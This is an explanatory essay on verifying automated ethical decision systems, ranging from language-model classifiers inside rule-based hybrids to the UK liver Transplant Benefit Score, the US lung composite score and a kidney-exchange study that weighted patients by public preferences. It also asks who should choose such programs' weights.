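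*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a limit of rule-based checks with an example from drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in a factory, a language model could read the reports and classify the problem as minor, major or critical. A rule-based program could guarantee that the classification happens at the right stage, that it is one of the three permitted words and that "critical" always leads to a report to the regulator. But if the model classifies a dangerous contamination as minor, every rule is satisfied and nobody tells the regulator.

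*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a robot controller in which a language model reads a description of a task and estimates how likely it is to be unethical. A formula turns the estimate into a risk score, and the robot stops if the score reaches a fixed threshold. Anyone can verify that final comparison, but it depends on the model's classifications, which were only about 73% accurate in tests. The model labelled 419 of 1,285 unacceptable examples, almost a third, as acceptable.

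Even a model that extracts facts fairly accurately can be an unreliable first step when a decision depends on several of them. If it extracts each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every fact right in about 77% of cases with five facts and 60% of cases with ten.

A hybrid at least makes it possible to find these errors. Before applying the rules, the program can display each fact next to the sentence it came from and ask a nurse or claimant to confirm it. It can also record "not mentioned" separately from "no", so that failing to mention a refusal doesn't count as consent. Rombach and colleagues suggest measuring how uncertain the model is about a classification and sending doubtful ones to a person. None of these checks would reliably reveal a fact that the program has no category for.

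### Choosing between the designs

A language model's great advantage is that its designers don't have to predict every relevant feature of a case. The program for choosing between two patients could not take into account that one of them was the only surgeon on duty, but a language model that read this in a description of the case might well point it out. A user can also ask about a consideration that the designers never thought of.

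When a model gives advice, whether people can check its written reasoning may matter more than whether that reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that an ethics committee has overlooked the patient's sister, the members can check whether this is true and whether it matters. They don't need to know why the model produced the sentence, because they will make the decision and give their own reasons.

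But when the system's output is the decision, anyone contesting it needs to know which facts would have changed it. If the program in Ana's case withholds a drug because of her allergy and her competent refusal, correcting the record on both points is guaranteed to reverse the decision. If a language model gives the same two reasons, the same corrections might change nothing, because those reasons may not have produced its answer. The user can rerun the model with the corrected facts, but this tests only that one change, and different wording might produce a different result.

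A hybrid is therefore the better choice in a narrow domain with settled rules, such as an income limit, provided that someone confirms the facts. Its trace is faithful from the confirmed facts onwards. In a broad domain, the rules will often conflict or fail to cover a case, as happened with the patient who asked the AI therapist not to intervene. If the designer lets the language model decide these hard cases, the system will have no faithful trace for them.

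## What has organ allocation shown about checking such programs in use?

Organ allocation is a narrow domain, but health services have used programs in it for years, so there is a public record of what outsiders could check. Donated organs are scarce, so someone must choose between patients who could all use the same one. Health services make that choice using a score that turns urgency, expected benefit and fairness into numbers, which makes the score an ethical decision framework even if its designers think of it as statistics.

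*Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* lists urgency, utility and transplant benefit as the three main principles for ranking patients, and says that scientific fact alone can't establish an allocation system. In an invented example, a program estimates how much of the next five years each of three patients would live with and without a newly available liver.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with this liver | Gain |
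|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| George | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Helen | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Urgency favours Farah, who will die soonest without a transplant. Utility favours Helen, who would live longest with one, and benefit favours George, who would gain the most from one.

### How the UK ranks liver patients

The UK chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the body that runs the scheme, explains that a working group formed in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations compared need, utility and benefit with the existing system, in which each transplant unit chose among its own patients. The national scheme began on 20 March 2018 and ranks most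 adults by their Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The policy calls the second quantity "need", which defines that ambiguous word for this program. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the scheme's developers built a statistical model for each quantity from national records. The developers then simulated the allocation on patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

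The policy lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, disease group, blood results and previous abdominal surgery, and six about the donor, including age, diabetes and cause of death. Each patient's score depends on both, so it changes with every liver. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one affects the score. For example, the policy still lists whether the patient is in hospital, although NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that its statisticians set this factor to zero in May 2023 for patients without cancer.

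Several rules operate outside the score. The program first offers a liver to higher-priority groups, such as super-urgent patients. It then picks one of two lists at random. There is a 90% chance that it picks the main list, which is for patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer and uses the score. Otherwise it picks the list for patients with "variant syndromes", such as an unbearable itch, which uses waiting time. On the main list, the program considers only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight. It calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any tie by registration number.

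Anyone can check the random choice against the results. Excluding the first wave of COVID-19, 4,910 livers had reached this stage by September 2025, and the program sent 4,419 to the main list and 491 to the other, a split of exactly 90% to 10%. Other faults cannot be seen from outside. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver program that affected how many patients appeared on its list for an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change after eight days. The published policy was correct, so reading it would not have revealed this failure of verification.

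The score also explains only who gets an offer. Surgeons can decline a liver, and one patient received 34 offers in seven and a half years. The scheme does not score livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped, which made up 6,691 of the 12,838 offered in that period. Hospitals choose which of their own patients get those livers. A patient who has become sicker since their record was last updated could also rank too low, so NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* requires hospitals to update the records regularly.

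### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues examined how the scheme treated patients with liver cancer. In its first three years, excluding the COVID suspension, these patients rarely received a liver through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

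Those figures came from national reports and could not by themselves show that the program was wrong, because a benefit score is supposed to pass over some very ill patients if a transplant would help them little. Attia and colleagues therefore tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, adding cancer and changing nothing else. Adding cancer made an offer less likely, because the program predicted that cancer would improve survival without a transplant. The relative effect was 2.08 for a small cancer, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for multiple cancers.

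With such an error, adding a tumour could double George's expected survival without a transplant, from 1.5 years to 3. If his expected survival with a transplant stayed at 4.5 years, his score would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. Farah, with a score of 2.0, would then rank first, and George would lose the liver because he has cancer as well as liver disease.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why the error was hard to notice. The program uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, based on different data. Each model's weights can look sensible, and the absurdity appears only when someone enters the same patient's details into both.

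The data may have skewed the model because patients with cancer often join the list with healthier livers. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) found that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the list than similar patients without it. But it also found that patients with cancer more often have better liver function, and that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. Giving cancer patients a lower priority on average could therefore be right, even though a tumour should not be expected to help any patient live longer.

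Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the scheme has reduced deaths on the waiting list. The return of cancer is a good reason to lower the estimate of survival after a transplant, but not to raise the estimate of survival without one, which was the error reported in the letter.

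NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues describe that revision as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In a joint statement in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups were still asking whether the revision had worked. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease.

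### The five-year limit and younger patients

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

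She then found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison, one of the letter's co-authors, had built with his team. It let her see how the score treated younger patients without having to understand the statistics. A patient can change an entry and see the effect on the score.

The score disadvantages younger patients because it counts only the first five years. The table below uses invented figures for two patients.

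| | Gain over five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, 30 | 4.6 − 3.5 = 1.1 | 40 − 6 = 34 |
| Jack, 65 | 4.4 − 2.0 = 2.4 | 14 − 2.5 = 11.5 |

Ines would gain about three times as many years as Jack, but the score ranks him first. She is more likely to survive the next five years without a transplant, and the score leaves out the decades she would gain after that. The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up.

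A patient group had pointed this out through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Later evidence supports the warning. A 2024 modelling study, quoted in the joint statement from PSC Support, found that the predicted benefit was greater for older patients, even those not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

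The five-year limit also makes the score mostly a measure of urgency in practice, which the formula alone doesn't reveal. According to Narayanan and colleagues, most groups of patients have an expected survival of about 4.5 years with a transplant, because the program ignores everything after the fifth year. If that number were the same for everyone, subtracting "need" from it would put the patients with the shortest expected survival without a transplant first. The UK adopted the score to consider benefit as well as urgency.

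A lifetime measure would raise objections too, since it would put almost every 30-year-old ahead of almost every 65-year-old. Under the present score, livers have gone to older patients more often than before the scheme began, and death rates have become more equal across ages, effects that some people would consider fair. Whether a health service should aim for equal death rates or the most years of life is a question of validation, which more accurate predictions won't answer.

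### What the scheme's administrators can claim

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. They also report that survival from the date of joining the list rose, while survival after a transplant did not worsen. These were the aims the working group had been given, and testing the formula only on invented patients would not have shown that the scheme was meeting them.

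The longer record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though COVID-19 disrupted some of those years. The UK also began sharing livers nationally when it introduced the score, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the formula. A fall in overall deaths could also hide a rise among younger patients or patients with cancer, unless somebody reports the results for each group.

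NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a draft that September, the review recommended a score based on need that also considers quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. The charity welcomed all of these but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow.

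Removing age would not be enough to make the score count the years that younger patients stand to gain. If Ines and Jack had identical records apart from their ages, a five-year score without age would give them the same result. That might be the fairest result, but it would mean choosing to ignore how long patients have left to live rather than measuring it better.

### A points system for lungs

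The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's allocation rules, began using a composite score for lungs on 9 March 2023. Each candidate gets points for several attributes, and the maximum points for all attributes add up to 100. The table gives the maximum for each attribute at launch and compares two invented candidates, Kofi (blood type O) and Lena (type A), for lungs from a type O donor.

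| Attribute | Maximum | Kofi | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (risk of dying without a transplant) | 25 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Blood type | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Height | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 5 | 6 |
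| Total | 100 | 34.5 | 35.5 |

Lena gets the offer by one point. Kofi can see that her 4.5-point lead on expected survival cancels his leads on urgency and blood type, and that he lost because the lungs are easier to get to her. He can also see that he would have won if he had once donated a kidney, and can ask why that should matter. Patients get no such breakdown of the UK score.

The table still leaves out how statistical models calculate the points for urgency and survival, so an error like the one about cancer could be hidden in the 12.5 points Kofi received for expected survival.

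The blood-type points proved too low for patients with type O. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients with any blood type can receive those lungs. The previous system gave nearby patients with the donor's blood type priority over patients with a different but compatible type. The new score ranked them all on one list and used a few points to protect those with type O. Within months, the network's monitoring data showed that type O candidates were receiving transplants at a lower rate than before.

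On 27 September 2023, the network began giving type O candidates a larger points advantage. If Kofi's blood type earned him the full 5 points, his total would rise to 37.5 and he would get the offer. Anyone could have read in the original policy how little blood type counted. But whether it counted enough depended on who was waiting and who donated, so the network needed results as well as the formula to judge that.

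The correction took less than seven months. A points scale is much easier to change than a pair of statistical models, and the network could see which entry to change. It also had a clear sign of failure, because few people would defend a system that gave patients a worse chance of a transplant just because they had type O blood, whereas opinions differ much more about whether a 30-year-old should come before a 65-year-old.

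### Turning public opinion into weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried to take weights from the public. Kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors if each patient's donor suits the other patient. A program searches a large pool for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, and a standard program picks one arbitrarily.

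The researchers first asked people which features of a patient should matter. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits before their illness and other health problems. A few hundred online participants saw the patients in pairs and chose which of the two should get the kidney. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each type of patient.

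| Age | Alcohol | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one drink a month | none | 1.00 |
| 30 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.24 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | none | 0.10 |
| 70 | one drink a month | none | 0.07 |
| 70 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.04 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.02 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | none | 0.01 |
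| 70 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The method, called a Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

probability of choosing patient A over patient B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

For the healthy light drinkers aged 30 and 70, this gives 1.00 / 1.07, so about 93% of choices should favour the younger one. The gap between the scores will be huge if nearly everyone agrees on a preference, even a slight one, so it doesn't mean that the participants thought one of them was worth fourteen of the other.

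Freedman's group therefore used the scores only to break ties. The program still finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination of that size with the highest total score. This prevents it from choosing one transplant for a younger patient over two for older patients.

Adding the scores can still produce odd results. Suppose one combination would treat the patients at the top and bottom of the table, for a total of 1.003, and another would treat two patients from the second row, for 0.48. The program picks the first combination, although it includes the patient whom the public ranked last. The survey participants never compared pairs of patients, so they never endorsed this choice.

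In simulations, the standard program matched all eight patient types at about the same rate. With the new weights, it matched the higher-scoring types more often and the lower-scoring types less often. The effect was greatest among patients whose blood types made them hard to match, since they are most likely to be left unmatched when combinations tie.

The researchers offered this as a demonstration and did not recommend the weights for real patients. A simulation also can't show how people would respond to the rule. Hospitals would mostly have to rely on patients to report how much they drank, and a patient who knew the weights would have a strong reason to report only one drink a month.

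### Who may choose the numbers

In the UK, the Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy, and a clinical governance group within NHS Blood and Transplant approves it. For the US lung score, a committee of the network invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the attributes in pairs. The committee then chose the weights, and the network's board approved them. In the work by Freedman's group, survey participants ranked the patients, but the researchers decided how to use the ranking.

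Doctors and statisticians are the right people to estimate how long a patient will live, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether a child should get 20 extra points or whether a sixth year of survival should count. In the UK, the five-year limit entered the program as a decision about data, so it was easy to treat as a technical matter.

Narayanan and colleagues worry that automation favours utilitarian policies because other moral considerations are hard to quantify. They would accept such policies only if they resulted from a democratic process. Designers can quantify considerations other than total survival, since the lung score gives points to children and past donors, and the UK reserves a tenth of its main supply for variant syndromes. The point about democratic process is stronger, because it is harder to say who is entitled to pick those numbers.

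A public survey has a better claim to represent the population than a committee does, but its participants may know little about the illness and may be prejudiced against some patients. Many health services would refuse to penalise heavy drinkers even if most people wanted them to. Patient groups know what it is like to wait. The statement from PSC Support and other charities describes people who could not work or sleep, and one who had planned suicide. The present score measures none of this. But each group also has its own members to protect. PSC Support, for example, asks for extra points for patients with PSC.

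Consulting all of them takes time. Narayanan and colleagues mention a US kidney algorithm whose designers involved the public for a decade, while a far worse system stayed in use. A public body could shorten the process by making the final decision itself, provided it had to answer objections with evidence. When the patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, the developers already had the models and the records of past patients. They could have simulated the allocation, counted the livers that went to each age group, and published the result before the scheme's first offer.
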